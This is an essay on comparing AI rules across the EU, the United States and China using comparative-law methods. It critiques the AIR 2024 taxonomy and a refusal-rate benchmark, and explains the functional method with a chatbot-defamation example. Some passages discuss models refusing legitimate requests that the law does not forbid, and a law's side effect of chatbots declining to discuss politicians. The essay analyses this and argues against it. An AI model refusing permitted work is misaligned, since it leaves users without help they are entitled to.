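# Comparing AI rules across jurisdictions with the methods of comparative law

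## What is compared, and why AI risk categories do not line up

Since about 2021, the European Union, the United States and China have each written rules for artificial intelligence, and the companies that build AI models have written their own. These texts cover many of the same subjects, such as privacy and discrimination, which come up in almost all of them. They differ in language, form, whom they bind and the consequences of ignoring them. Researchers, compliance staff and people who test AI models need to compare them, and usually do so by reducing each text to a list of risks and matching the lists.

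A rule here is any text that sets out what someone must, may or should do about AI, including statutes, regulations, standards, executive orders and company policies. A risk category is a label under which a researcher groups harms or uses of AI that rules mention, such as "discrimination" or "automated decision-making". The people who wrote the rule may never have used that label. A crosswalk is a table that matches items in one rulebook to items in another, so a reader can start from a clause of EU law and find the nearest Chinese clause. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a leading attempt at a shared list, lists 314 risk categories drawn from 24 government and company texts.

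### Four groups of texts

The EU group consists of legislation, centred on the AI Act of 2024. The Act is a regulation, the kind of EU law that applies directly in every member state. Comparisons often add the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The articles and annexes of a regulation create the duties. The recitals, introductory paragraphs placed before the articles, explain the law's purpose but create no duty by themselves. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who draft EU laws, forbids "normative provisions" in recitals.

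For the United States, most comparisons from 2024 rely on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. This one directed agencies to take about 150 actions, a few of which would have led to binding duties for AI developers. Researchers also include the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and sometimes state laws or bills.

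China's group consists mostly of administrative regulations on particular services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued separate measures on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media) and generative AI. Researchers also include trial rules on ethics review and the Basic Security Requirements for generative AI, a technical standard (a published specification of how to carry out a task or meet a requirement). An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks, including "promotion of ethnic hatred", that companies must mitigate in their models' output.

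Company texts are mainly usage policies, which set contractual terms for what customers may do with a company's models. Some cover a whole platform, while others are part of the licence for a single model that anyone can download. OpenAI's policy of January 2024, for instance, barred customers from giving tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Some developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models.

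### Who has the duty, and how firmly

Listing rules makes it easy to forget their addressees, the people or bodies on whom they place duties. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it in the course of work. In the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers to common questions, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and a bank that uses the tool is a deployer. The American executive order addressed federal agencies, and a usage policy addresses customers. The word "discrimination" can therefore appear in all three texts while the duties fall on three different parties, a difference that a table with a tick in each column doesn't show.

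The other property that is lost is legal force, meaning whether and how a text binds. An EU regulation binds by law, and a usage policy binds through a contract. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's bans as non-binding, although a company would be unwise to ignore them. Standards fall between binding and non-binding texts. An EU provider may disregard a harmonised standard (one prepared at the Commission's request to support an EU law), but a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming the system complies.

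The number of risk categories in EU law depends on which texts are counted. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* counts 23 mid-level categories in the EU texts when recitals are included, but only 7 in the mandatory requirements of the AI Act. Both numbers describe EU law in some sense, but readers learn very little from either unless they know which texts it covers.

### What comparative law adds

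Comparative law is the branch of legal scholarship that studies how different legal systems deal with similar matters. Its scholars learned long before AI not to assume that matching words have the same meaning. Some terms have no equivalent in another system. The European Union's drafting manual warns against the French concept of *faute*, which has no direct equivalent in English or German law, and recommends plainer terms such as "illegality" or "breach", depending on the context. Two systems may also use the same word for different things, or reach much the same result by means that look unrelated, such as a licence in one country and the threat of a lawsuit in another. Many comparatists therefore use the functional method, which starts from a practical problem and asks how each system handles it. They also read a rule together with the courts, agencies and habits that give it effect.

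### The example of "high-risk"

The AI Act allows companies to sell and use "high-risk" AI systems if they meet certain duties, although to most readers the term sounds like it describes systems that should be banned.

Article 1 of the EU AI Act lists "prohibitions of certain AI practices" and "specific requirements for high-risk AI systems" as separate items. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept them separate. The European Commission counts nine bans in Article 5, including those on social scoring and on the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

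The European Commission's online text of *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by listed EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second applies if the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and law enforcement.

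Software that sorts CVs for recruiters belongs to the high-risk class. Its provider may sell it, but from 2 December 2027 must first have assessed and reduced the risks, used data of adequate quality, built in logging and human oversight, and written the documentation that lets an authority check all this. Under *Recital 46*, high-risk systems should reach the market "only" if they comply with mandatory requirements. A recital creates no duty, but this one is good evidence of the class's purpose.

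A use listed in Annex III can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because the software performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format might be exempt on this ground, but one that profiles applicants never is. High-risk status also does not make a use lawful under other laws, such as those on data protection (*Recital 63*), so "allowed subject to duties" means only that the use is allowed under the AI Act.

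The Act can also ban some uses of a technology and classify others as high-risk. It bans AI that reads people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety reasons, and treats emotion recognition in other settings as high-risk. Similarly, most deepfakes need a label, but from December 2026 the Act bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A researcher who uses "emotion recognition" or "deepfakes" as a single category groups a ban with a conditional permission, and no one can later tell them apart from the category alone.

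Published comparisons have misclassified practices under the EU AI Act. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* includes subliminal manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people among its examples of "high-risk" categories, although Article 5 prohibits both. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists undisclosed chatbots and systems that produce deepfakes among the practices prohibited by Article 5, but the Act mostly regulates these through disclosure duties.

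The confusion affects testing. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models declined requests in 11 categories that they classed as "unacceptable" or "high-risk" under the Act. The best family of models declined about 71% of the time, and they interpreted the shortfall as a gap between the models' safeguards and the law's requirements. That interpretation is at least arguable for banned practices, but it fails for high-risk uses because the Act contains no general duty to refuse such requests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that refusing everything may not be ideal, since jurisdictions and uses differ, but they do not adjust their scoring of the 11 categories to reflect this.

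### Three reasons to compare

How much this matters depends on what the comparison is for. People compare AI rules to understand the laws, to help a company comply in several places, or to test models. A table that serves one of these purposes can mislead badly when used for another.

Understanding the laws requires knowing their reasons and history as well as the duties they impose. Chun and colleagues trace differences between the EU, China and the United States partly to how far each trusts central authority or the market. Sun (2026), in *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, likewise describes the three approaches and then explains why they differ. Recitals are useful evidence of these reasons and history, and so is an executive order that a later president revoked. History also helps explain the term "high-risk". Chun and colleagues recount that the AI Act began as a product-safety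 law and took on a fundamental-rights agenda at the European Parliament's insistence. Product-safety law commonly allows a dangerous article to be sold once it has passed an assessment. It is therefore much more useful to ask how China or the United States treats software that sorts job applicants than whether either has a tier called "high-risk".

A company that sells the same CV-sorting tool in several markets needs a narrower comparison. It needs a crosswalk of duties, with a row for each thing it must do and columns for who must do it, by what date, and with what proof. For the EU, the rows would include a conformity assessment before sale (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and registration in an EU database. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if their system's output is used there. A count of shared risk categories is nearly useless for this purpose,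 because two jurisdictions may both mention discrimination but require entirely different paperwork, and one well-kept set of test records might satisfy two laws that have no category in common.

Testing models is the most demanding of the three because the tester has to decide which responses comply with a rule. Zeng and colleagues wrote 5,694 prompts, sent them to 22 models, and mainly measured the refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines to carry out. This works only where a rule settles what a model should do with a given request. The AI Act's high-risk rules, for example, do not forbid a model to rank CVs. They require records, human supervision and documentation, none of which is visible in the model's reply. Zeng and colleagues partly acknowledge this difficulty, noting that their benchmark treats the model as if it were the entire system.

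Even a ban does not necessarily require a model to refuse. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban on non-consensual intimate images, has a recital listing safeguards that providers could use, including training the model to refuse, cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. In principle, a provider could comply with a model that seldom refuses, as long as the other safeguards reliably stop the images. That provider would still score poorly if the model were tested without those safeguards.

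### The order of the work

Most of the errors above come from doing things in the wrong order, usually by drawing up categories before deciding what they are for. The following order is sounder.

1. Settle the aim, since it decides which texts and which details matter.
2. Choose the point of comparison, the common measure against which to set the rules. It should be a practical problem in neutral words: "software that ranks job applicants" will do, and "high-risk system" will not, because the term already belongs to one of the laws.
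3. Select the texts, and record the legal force, addressee and date of each provision.
4. Read the provisions in the original language, or with someone who can, and find out how officials and courts apply them.
5. Place company policies beside the law while keeping them marked as contracts.
6. Code the passages, that is, assign them to categories, and have a second person do the same independently to see how often the two agree.
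7. Build whatever the aim called for. For compliance that is a crosswalk. For testing it is a set of prompts, and each prompt should lead back to a provision that settles what the model ought to do.

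## A leading attempt: the AIR 2024 list of 314 categories

Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and seven colleagues built AIR 2024 by starting with the texts and deriving the categories from them. *Generative AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), written for a workshop on AI and law, describes their aim as analysing how companies and governments "conceptualize risk". Much of the list's design makes sense for studying what worries the people who write rules, but it works less well for counting legal duties.

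### From 24 documents to four levels

The team collected eight government documents and 16 company documents. Of the government documents, five are the Chinese texts introduced above, two are EU laws (the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), and one is US President Biden's executive order. The company documents are usage policies, licences and user agreements from nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu.

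The researchers read these documents line by line and wrote down every risk they found. When two texts described much the same risk in different words, the researchers reworded it as one label covering both. They then grouped the labels into progressively broader categories.

For example, one sentence in the American order warns against uses of AI that erode rights, make jobs worse, subject workers to excessive surveillance, reduce competition, create new dangers to health and safety or disrupt the labour force. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues turned four of these six harms into separate categories under the heading "Disempowering Workers". That heading belongs to "Economic Harm", which belongs to "Societal Risks".

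The finished list has four levels, numbered from the broadest (level 1) to the narrowest (level 4).

| Level 1 | Level 2 categories | Level 3 categories | Level 4 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues compare governments at level 3 because the EU and American texts are seldom more specific than that, though the Chinese texts often are.

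The team did the extraction by hand. A language model could have sorted the passages much faster, but the work depends on fine differences of wording, and a model can merge two near-synonyms without any sign that a distinction has been lost. Reading by hand still leaves plenty of room for judgement. For example, the team filed the AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities under "Hate/Toxicity", but another reader might well have put it under manipulation.

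AIR 2024 omits US state laws and older federal statutes, such as those against discrimination in hiring and lending. It also omits the voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, although the executive order drew on it. The company policies it covers include no frontier safety frameworks. Canada is missing because its AI bill was still a draft, even though one of the nine developers, Cohere, is Canadian. These choices are defensible for a first attempt, but they mean that "the US" in AIR 2024 refers to a single executive order.

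### How multiplication produced 132 categories

Legal and rights-related risks make up 145 of the 314 categories, or 46%. Most of the 145 come from a decision about how to count, so the high share doesn't mean that rule-makers care about these risks more than any others.

For discrimination, the team listed three activities (discriminating in employment, benefits or services; characterising someone's identity; and classifying individuals) and 20 protected traits, from race and religion to occupation and age. They paired every activity with every trait to get 60 categories. For privacy, they paired eight activities, such as unauthorised disclosure, with nine types of sensitive data to get 72. These 132 categories make up 42% of the whole list and all but 13 of the legal and rights categories.

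If the team had listed each activity, trait and data type only once, the two grids would have shrunk from 132 entries to 40. The full list would then have 222 categories, and the legal and rights share would fall to 24% without any change in the rules.

AIR 2024 also applies its method unevenly. Its heading for hate speech covers "inciting", "promoting" and "expressing" hatred, and lists the same 20 traits, but it counts each trait only once, for 20 categories. If it had counted each trait once per verb, in line with its treatment of discrimination, the heading would have 60 categories and the whole list 354.

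Multiplying also creates categories that may have no source. "Characterising someone's identity by pregnancy status" is on the list because each half appears in some document, whether or not any document combines them. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues concede that firms don't typically try to mitigate each of the 72 privacy risks separately. They defend the grid as a prompt for testers, since a model might protect health data well and location data badly. That is reasonable for testing, but it doesn't support a claim like "this law covers 80 of 314 risks". A statute that lists 20 traits could score far higher than one that forbids all unlawful discrimination in a single phrase, even if courts read the shorter one just as broadly.

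Drafting style affects the count outside the grids too. "Disrupting Social Order", which the team found only in Chinese texts, has 12 subcategories. Four of them cover incitement to unlawful assemblies, associations, processions and demonstrations, which a drafter elsewhere might have covered with one word. Totals at level 4 therefore partly reflect how many items each drafter chose to list separately.

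Level 3 has this problem to a lesser degree. "Discriminatory Activities" and "Protected Characteristics" are separate categories at that level, so a clause against age discrimination in hiring can count twice. Privacy is likewise split between "Unauthorized Privacy Violations" and "Types of Sensitive Data".

### The totals for each government

AIR 2024 gives two totals for the EU. The AI Act and the GDPR together, with recitals, cover 23 of the 45 level-3 categories, and the AI Act's mandatory requirements alone cover 7. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues present the difference as the gap between binding and non-binding text, but the smaller total also leaves out the GDPR's articles, which are as binding as the Act's. A count of all binding duties in the two laws, which AIR 2024 does not include, might be higher than 7.

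Zeng and colleagues add to the confusion in their later benchmark, which is built on the list. They count 11 categories as "unacceptable" or "high-risk" under the AI Act, while the original has 7 under nearly the same description. They also attribute all 23 EU categories to the Act, without mentioning the GDPR. They don't explain either change, although several of them also worked on the original list.

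China's total is also 23, and the measures on generative AI alone cover 20 of those categories. The matching totals don't show that coverage is equal, because the Chinese number comes from five documents, including a technical standard and a set of trial rules, and the team never split it by legal force as they did the EU number. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues describe China's approach as the most detailed and strict of the three. They also mark a few categories as unique to China, including harm to reputation, which is doubtful because other countries have long had defamation law.

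The total for the United States is 20 in a chart's caption and 16 in the text that discusses the chart. Counting the chart's entries would presumably show which is right, but people who cite the work tend to copy a stated number. Neither figure separates duties from aspirations. Most of the order told federal agencies what to do, so an American equivalent of the EU's 7 would probably be very small.

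The order's sentence about workers says what should not happen. AIR 2024 lists this as a risk "prohibited" by the order and missing from every other regulation and company policy in the set. In the benchmark paper, Zeng and colleagues contradict this by describing the same risk as prohibited under both the order and the EU AI Act. In both papers, "prohibited" is too strong a word for the American text, which only states an aspiration.

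### Seven shared categories, or ten

The finding most likely to travel is that the EU, the United States and China share seven risk categories. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues take this as a sign of "global consensus" on some of the most pressing risks. The sentence in which they name the seven lists ten, arranged here by level-1 group:

- System and operational risks (three): Advice in Heavily Regulated Industries, Automated Decision-Making, and Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems
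- Societal risks (two): Misrepresentation and Unfair Market Practices
- Legal and rights-related risks (five): Discriminatory Activities, Types of Sensitive Data, Unauthorized Privacy Violations, Violating Specific Types of Rights, and Other Unlawful/Criminal Activities

The benchmark paper gives a different list of shared categories. Zeng and colleagues again say there are seven, but they name six items, two of which are pairs (both discrimination categories and both privacy categories), making eight categories by the official numbering. Compared with the other version, this list drops Unfair Market Practices, Violating Specific Types of Rights and Other Unlawful/Criminal Activities, and adds Protected Characteristics.

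Exactly seven categories appear in both versions, which may be where the number comes from, but this is a guess because the team doesn't explain it. There is some independent reason to doubt one of the three categories that disappeared, unfair market practices. AIR 2024 notes elsewhere that only DeepSeek and Baidu have policies on it, and suggests that these two Chinese companies were adapting to regional rules. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a category that all three jurisdictions supposedly share.

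Any statement about overlap depends heavily on which number is used. The table below gives the shared categories as a percentage of each jurisdiction's total.

| Shared categories | EU or China (23) | US, caption (20) | US, text (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, as announced | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| 8, as numbered in the benchmark paper | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| 10, as listed in AIR 2024 | 43% | 50% | 63% |

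The share of the EU's risk categories common to all three jurisdictions is less than a third if they share seven categories and well over two-fifths if they share ten. For the United States, the share ranges from about a third to nearly two-thirds, wide enough to support an argument for either divergence or convergence. Every cell in the table uses the EU count that includes recitals. If only the AI Act's mandatory requirements counted, the three jurisdictions could share at most seven categories, not ten.

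Zeng, Klyman and colleagues also argue that the agreement extends beyond the category names. They write that all three jurisdictions specify risks of algorithmic bias, missing human oversight and erroneous decisions within automated decision-making. But none of those risks is among the ten level-4 categories the team placed under that heading. The ten are mostly subjects of decision, such as credit, employment, housing and migration, plus practices like profiling and social scoring. The claim may still be true of the laws, but the list can't confirm it because it sorts automated decisions by what they are about rather than by what can go wrong with them.

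### What the list does well

These faults are visible largely because the team published every subcategory in the list. AIR 2024 started from texts that governments and companies had issued, whereas many lists of AI risks start from earlier research or their compilers' intuitions. It also put Chinese rules on the same footing as Western ones and described company policies and government rules in one vocabulary. A reader can quickly check whether any rulebook in the set mentions feudal superstitions, payday lending or water treatment plants.

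The team also counted the EU's mandatory requirements separately, rather than giving only the figure of 23. The comparison is flawed, as explained above, but it shows that a law can mention a risk without regulating it, a distinction that many summaries of the AI Act leave out.

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues' most useful point is their warning that "superficial alignment" at level 2 may hide a lack of any consistency at level 4. The same problem can arise at level 3. Harassment, for example, is a level-3 category with 11 subcategories, including bullying, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and cursing. One rulebook could forbid doxxing and another cursing, and both would be counted as covering harassment without sharing any prohibition within it. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues conclude that taxonomies should have more categories. This helps with vague labels but does not reveal differences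 in addressee or legal force. The warning also applies to their own list of shared categories, which is based on level 3.

Other researchers soon took up the list. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) records its addition in December 2024 and describes it as a systematic review of US, EU and Chinese regulations and "16 leading AI developers' policies". The 16 policies come from nine developers, not 16, and eight government documents are a small sample for a systematic review. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper with the same four top-level groups and describes it as consolidating "many existing taxonomies". If that paper is AIR 2024, the description omits its most distinctive feature, that its categories came from policies.

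The list most needs a link from each category back to the clause behind it. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which extracts the AI Act's high-risk requirements one by one, argues that until someone has traced the Act's risks to particular provisions, it is arbitrary which taxonomy to compare the Act with and how finely to match the entries. That seems right, and it applies directly to AIR 2024. A table giving the article, paragraph or recital behind every tick would settle whether the Act has 7 serious categories or 11, and whether the three jurisdictions share 7 or 10.

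### Source documents that have changed

AIR 2024 reflects rules as they stood in the first half of 2024, and several of its sources have since changed. In the benchmark paper, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the categories will need regular updates.

The AI Act was not yet in force when the team read it, and they expected it to take effect in late June 2024. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) records that it took effect on 1 August and that its demands have since proved "stable in kind but volatile in timing". However, the amendments of July 2026 changed more than timing. They banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, which gives the category "Non-Consensual Nudity" a binding EU source. In 2024 the team had found that category in the policy of only one company, Stability AI.

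China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 replaced the Basic Security Requirements in November 2025. Some of the most detailed Chinese entries in the list came from the old requirements and so need to be checked against the new standard.

Among the company policies, OpenAI's older usage policy had already lapsed when the list came out. The team included it alongside its January 2024 successor to show what had changed. OpenAI replaced that successor in October 2025.

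The revocation of the American order in January 2025 undermines the list most. It removes the only source that AIR 2024 gives for "Disempowering Workers". Because the order was the only American document in the set, removing it also leaves the United States with no categories, so the number shared by all three jurisdictions drops to zero. American law on discrimination, privacy and fraud still exists, but most of it was never in the set.

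## Choosing the point of comparison: the functional method

AIR 2024 could include a harm only if one of its source documents named it. The functional method instead starts from a practical problem, such as an injured pedestrian or an unpaid seller, and compares what each legal system does about it. Its main advantage for comparing AI rules is that it can find rules that never mention AI.

The functional method uses a problem as the point of comparison, or *tertium comparationis*. Without a point of comparison, researchers tend to measure other laws against their own. Mousourakis, in *Addressing Methodological Challenges in Comparative Law Research*, shows a better way to begin with a sample question: on what basis is an owner liable if a tile falls from the roof of a neglected house and hits a pedestrian? Houses, tiles and injured pedestrians exist everywhere, but "liable" is still a legal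 word, and "who pays?" would be plainer.

### From Rabel to Zweigert and Kötz

The method is usually traced to Ernst Rabel, a German-speaking jurist of the 1920s. According to *Conceptual Comparisons* (Brand, 2007), Rabel had two tasks in mind. The first was deciding which country's law governs a dispute with foreign elements. Courts must classify such a dispute before they can decide this, and countries classify disputes differently. The second was drafting a uniform law on the international sale of goods. Both tasks required him to look past national labels to the consequences of each law, and he expected this to reveal a common or best solution.

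Rabel never developed this into a theory. Michaels notes in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (2006) that Rabel made the suggestion "almost in passing". Rabel's student Max Rheinstein brought the idea to the United States and proposed using it for all comparative law.

Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz gave the method its best-known form in a textbook that first appeared in German around 1970. They held that "different legal systems give the same or very similar solutions" to the same problems of life, however different their histories and concepts. This claim underlies the presumption of similarity, the working assumption that developed legal systems reach similar practical results. Under this presumption, a researcher who finds a large difference should check again whether the question was free of legal concepts and whether the search was wide enough. Michaels points out that Zweigert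 wrote after a war fought on claims of insurmountable difference, when most lawyers presumed that foreign law was unlike their own.

### How a functional comparison proceeds

Brand divides a functional comparison into three steps. The researcher chooses a practical problem, describes how each legal system resolves it, and then lists, explains and evaluates the similarities and differences.

The second step is the hardest, because the relevant rule may belong to an unexpected branch of law. Michaels gives the example of surviving spouses, whom one country protects through inheritance law and another through family law. A researcher who read only the inheritance rules would wrongly conclude that the second country leaves surviving spouses with nothing. The researcher should also look beyond law, to customs and other social arrangements that deal with the same need. Few comparatists do this,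 which Michaels regards as a fault in their practice and not in the method.

A functional equivalent is a different rule or institution that does the same job in another system. Accident victims, for example, can get compensation through tort law, by suing whoever caused the harm, or through insurance. Michaels insists that this doesn't make the two similar. They are equivalent only as ways to compensate victims, and they differ in how well they deter carelessness and how much litigation they encourage.

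A non-binding measure can also be functionally equivalent to a binding one. In a trade dispute that Michaels describes, European governments complained that Japan's monitoring of its semiconductor makers prevented the companies from exporting below certain costs. Japan replied that monitoring was not a restriction. A panel under the GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, decided that the measure's formal character was irrelevant if it operated like a mandatory one. The same reasoning could apply to a "voluntary" AI framework, but only with evidence that companies treat it as compulsory.

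For the third step, it helps to describe the results in words that belong to neither system. For example, in some countries a buyer becomes the owner by agreement alone, and in others only when the goods change hands. Yet courts in both groups decide disputes in much the same way, and three rules cover them all. Agreement is enough between buyer and seller, the buyer needs possession against outsiders, and an outsider who knew about the agreement has to accept it even if the buyer lacks possession. Michaels thinks this description fits the different systems better than their own rules do.

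### Seven meanings of "function"

Michaels finds at least seven ideas of "function" in philosophy and the social sciences, and says that functional comparatists draw on all of them.

| Idea | What a function is |
|---|---|
| Finalism | A purpose that belongs to a thing's nature, so that problems contain their own correct solutions |
| Adaptionism | A contribution to social evolution, in which the best-adapted laws survive |
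| Classical functionalism | An institution's objective usefulness to society, whatever its makers intended |
| Instrumentalism | A goal that lawmakers pursue when they use law to steer society |
| Refined functionalism | An effect that research must establish, including effects nobody intended |
| Epistemological functionalism | A relation between things, as in mathematics, and not a property of either |
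| Equivalence functionalism | A relation between a problem and one of several possible answers |

Several of these meanings of "function" conflict. Suppose a law requires chatbot providers to remove false statements about people. An instrumentalist would say its function is to protect reputations, because the legislature intended that. A refined functionalist would also count unintended effects, such as chatbots that decline to discuss any politician. A finalist would think the problem itself calls for such a law, while an equivalence functionalist would expect that lawsuits or an industry complaints body might work instead. A comparatist who shifts from one meaning to another can seem to prove almost any claim about what a law is for.

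Michaels proposes keeping only equivalence functionalism. On this view, an institution is a possible answer to a problem but never a necessary one, and a legal system's character lies partly in the answers it did not adopt. Two systems with functionally equivalent rules may therefore reflect quite different values.

He sets this out in a notation adapted from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer. Let *a* be the problem, *x* the legal system and *y* the institution with which that system responds. One country's response is then *a x₁ y₁* and another's is *a x₂ y₂*. The problem stays fixed while the other two terms vary, so a researcher can try to explain the differences among institutions by the differences among legal systems. If the researcher instead sorts the responses by what they have in common, only *a* remains. A tick in AIR 2024's tables likewise records the problem but not the response.

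### A false statement about a real person

AIR 2024 treats damage to dignity, honour and reputation as specific to China, and the functional method can test that claim. China's measures on generative AI do require providers to respect other people's reputation and honour. To compare other systems, one can ask what a real, named person can do when a chatbot gives a user a false and damaging account of them. This is a better question than how each system protects a person whom a chatbot has defamed, because "defamation" is the name of one legal answer to the problem.

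The United States handles this problem mainly through state defamation law. The person must generally show that a false statement of fact reached someone else and that the defendant was at fault. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a test that is awkward to apply to a language model. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, holding, among other things, that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings about errors, and that the host had not shown fault.

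In the EU, defamation is mostly a matter for the member states. German courts, for example, protect a general right of personality and can order a defendant to stop spreading a false statement without proof of fault. The GDPR offers a second route, through a branch of law where few people would look for protection of reputation. It requires personal data to be accurate, lets people demand correction or erasure, and allows claims for compensation. A Norwegian man used this route in 2025, when he complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described him as a murderer of his own children. (Norway applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU.)

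China has both kinds of protection too. Its Civil Code protects reputation against insult and defamation, with remedies that include an apology, and its Personal Information Protection Law gives people a right to correct inaccurate data. The measures on generative AI also require providers that discover unlawful content to stop generating it and to retrain or otherwise fix the model.

| | United States | EU, with Germany as the national example | China |
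|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | State defamation law | GDPR, personality right and defamation law | Civil Code and personal information law |
| Need to prove fault | Yes | Not for correction or an order to stop | Generally for compensation, not for an order to stop |
| General right to correct inaccurate data | No federal right, though some states have one | Yes | Yes |
| AI-specific national or EU duty concerning reputation | No | No | Yes |

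All three systems therefore have some answer to the problem, although the American one may be hard to use. Only China, however, also wrote the protection into its AI rules and placed a continuing duty on the provider. Even if AIR 2024 is right about where the words appear, it does not follow that only China protects people's reputations from AI. The entry is doubtful even as a record of wording, because the GDPR was among the team's documents and its recital 75 lists "damage to the reputation" among the harms that data processing can cause.

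The pattern changes if the chatbot insults someone without making a false claim. American defamation law then offers little help, whereas German and Chinese law both have rules against insult. "Dignity, honour and reputation" therefore covers at least two problems, which a comparison should treat separately.

### Why the method is weak for ranking and unifying laws

Michaels argues that functional comparison can't show that one country's law is better than another's. If he is right, the table doesn't show that American law is worse. Equivalent institutions are by definition of equal value for the function under study, so the researcher needs some other standard to rank them, such as cost or the effect on other problems.

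He illustrates this with car accidents, for which New Zealand compensates victims through an insurance scheme and England through lawsuits. New Zealand arguably compensates people more cheaply, while the threat of a lawsuit arguably makes English drivers more careful. But New Zealand can also deter bad driving through criminal law, which has its own drawbacks, including crowded courts, so the researcher ends up comparing two entire legal systems. With chatbots, the American requirement to prove fault leaves some victims without a remedy but also protects people who publish criticism. Weighing remedies for victims against protection for critics is a policy judgement, which rankings of legal systems on a single scale tend to hide.

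Michaels thinks functional comparison supplies arguments against unifying laws, although Rabel hoped it would help to unify them. If two laws already produce similar results, a uniform text brings mostly formal gains, while lawyers have to learn new rules and the new text may fit badly with the law around it. He mentions that practitioners still show little interest in the United Nations convention on sales. EU directives are more promising because they bind member states to a result and let them choose the legal form. Even a correct count of the risk categories shared by the EU, the United States and China would therefore be weak evidence that they need a common rulebook.

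Michaels concedes that the functional method also works poorly for overlapping legal systems, because it treats societies and their legal systems as separate. This matters for AI because the same chatbot may be available in Berlin and Los Angeles, and its provider may apply the stricter country's rules in both. Comparing the two laws on paper would then overstate the difference that users experience.

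### Whose problem is it?

Critics have long objected that a researcher's home law shapes the supposedly neutral problem. Brand explains that this is hard to avoid because a social problem consists of facts and a judgement that they need a remedy, and that judgement varies from place to place. In the chatbot example, the question assumes that the person described is the one who needs help. Researchers who saw a different problem would collect different rules. An American lawyer might see the main problem as people using lawsuits to silence critics, while a Chinese official might start with the spread of false information and its effect on public order.

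Van Hoecke's *Methodology of Comparative Legal Research* (2015) describes how questions based on one legal tradition can spoil a project. Suppose a team sends correspondents around the world a questionnaire on divorce, with questions about grounds, procedure and consequences drawn from Western law. The answers will omit a husband's repudiation of his wife under Islamic law. They will also misrepresent African customary marriage, which largely lacks the concept of divorce. The team needs to understand marriage and family in each society before it writes the questions.

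Frankenberg (1985), in *Critical Comparisons*, wants researchers to examine their own legal education, interests and political assumptions. Brand summarises his procedure in three stages, which Frankenberg illustrates with court decisions on abortion. The researcher first looks at what happens when a legal framework strips a situation of its social context, then studies the framework's structure and politics, and finally restores the missing context. Brand objects, correctly, that this undermines functionalism without replacing it, but self-scrutiny can still improve a method.

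Michaels offers the best reply to the objection. He gives up the claim that problems are simply there to be found, and treats the wording of a problem as an interpretation that others may challenge. Brand, though a critic of functionalism, adds that outsiders sometimes notice assumptions too obvious for local lawyers to see. Neither point removes the bias, so a sensible precaution is to have a lawyer from each system redraft the question before anyone collects rules, and to publish the versions the team rejected.

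### Circular functions and assumed similarity

Another objection is that functional explanations are circular. A researcher identifies a problem by looking at a legal institution, then explains the institution as a response to that problem. Tort law may exist to compensate victims, to deter wrongdoers or to affirm certain values, and its existence doesn't show which. Brand adds that some laws solve no problem, such as those that legislatures pass for show and those that have long outlived their purpose. An institution can also serve several functions, and one study he cites found five distinct ones in collective labour contracts.

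Michaels admits the circularity but considers it harmless for a method of interpretation. An unfamiliar foreign institution can show researchers what problem a familiar domestic one was addressing, and they can use that understanding to search further. This seems right as long as they claim only a useful reading of the law, not that a problem *caused* it. A fair practical test is whether the wording of the problem leads researchers to rules they didn't already have in mind, as the chatbot question led to the GDPR.

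The presumption of similarity has attracted even more criticism. Critics say that researchers should try to disprove their hypotheses, whereas Zweigert and Kötz tell those who find a difference to keep looking until it disappears. Brand thinks the presumption works reasonably well within one cultural sphere but becomes increasingly pointless as the cultures compared grow more remote from each other. The comparatist Pierre Legrand goes much further, arguing on cultural grounds that functional comparison misses what is distinctive about each legal tradition.

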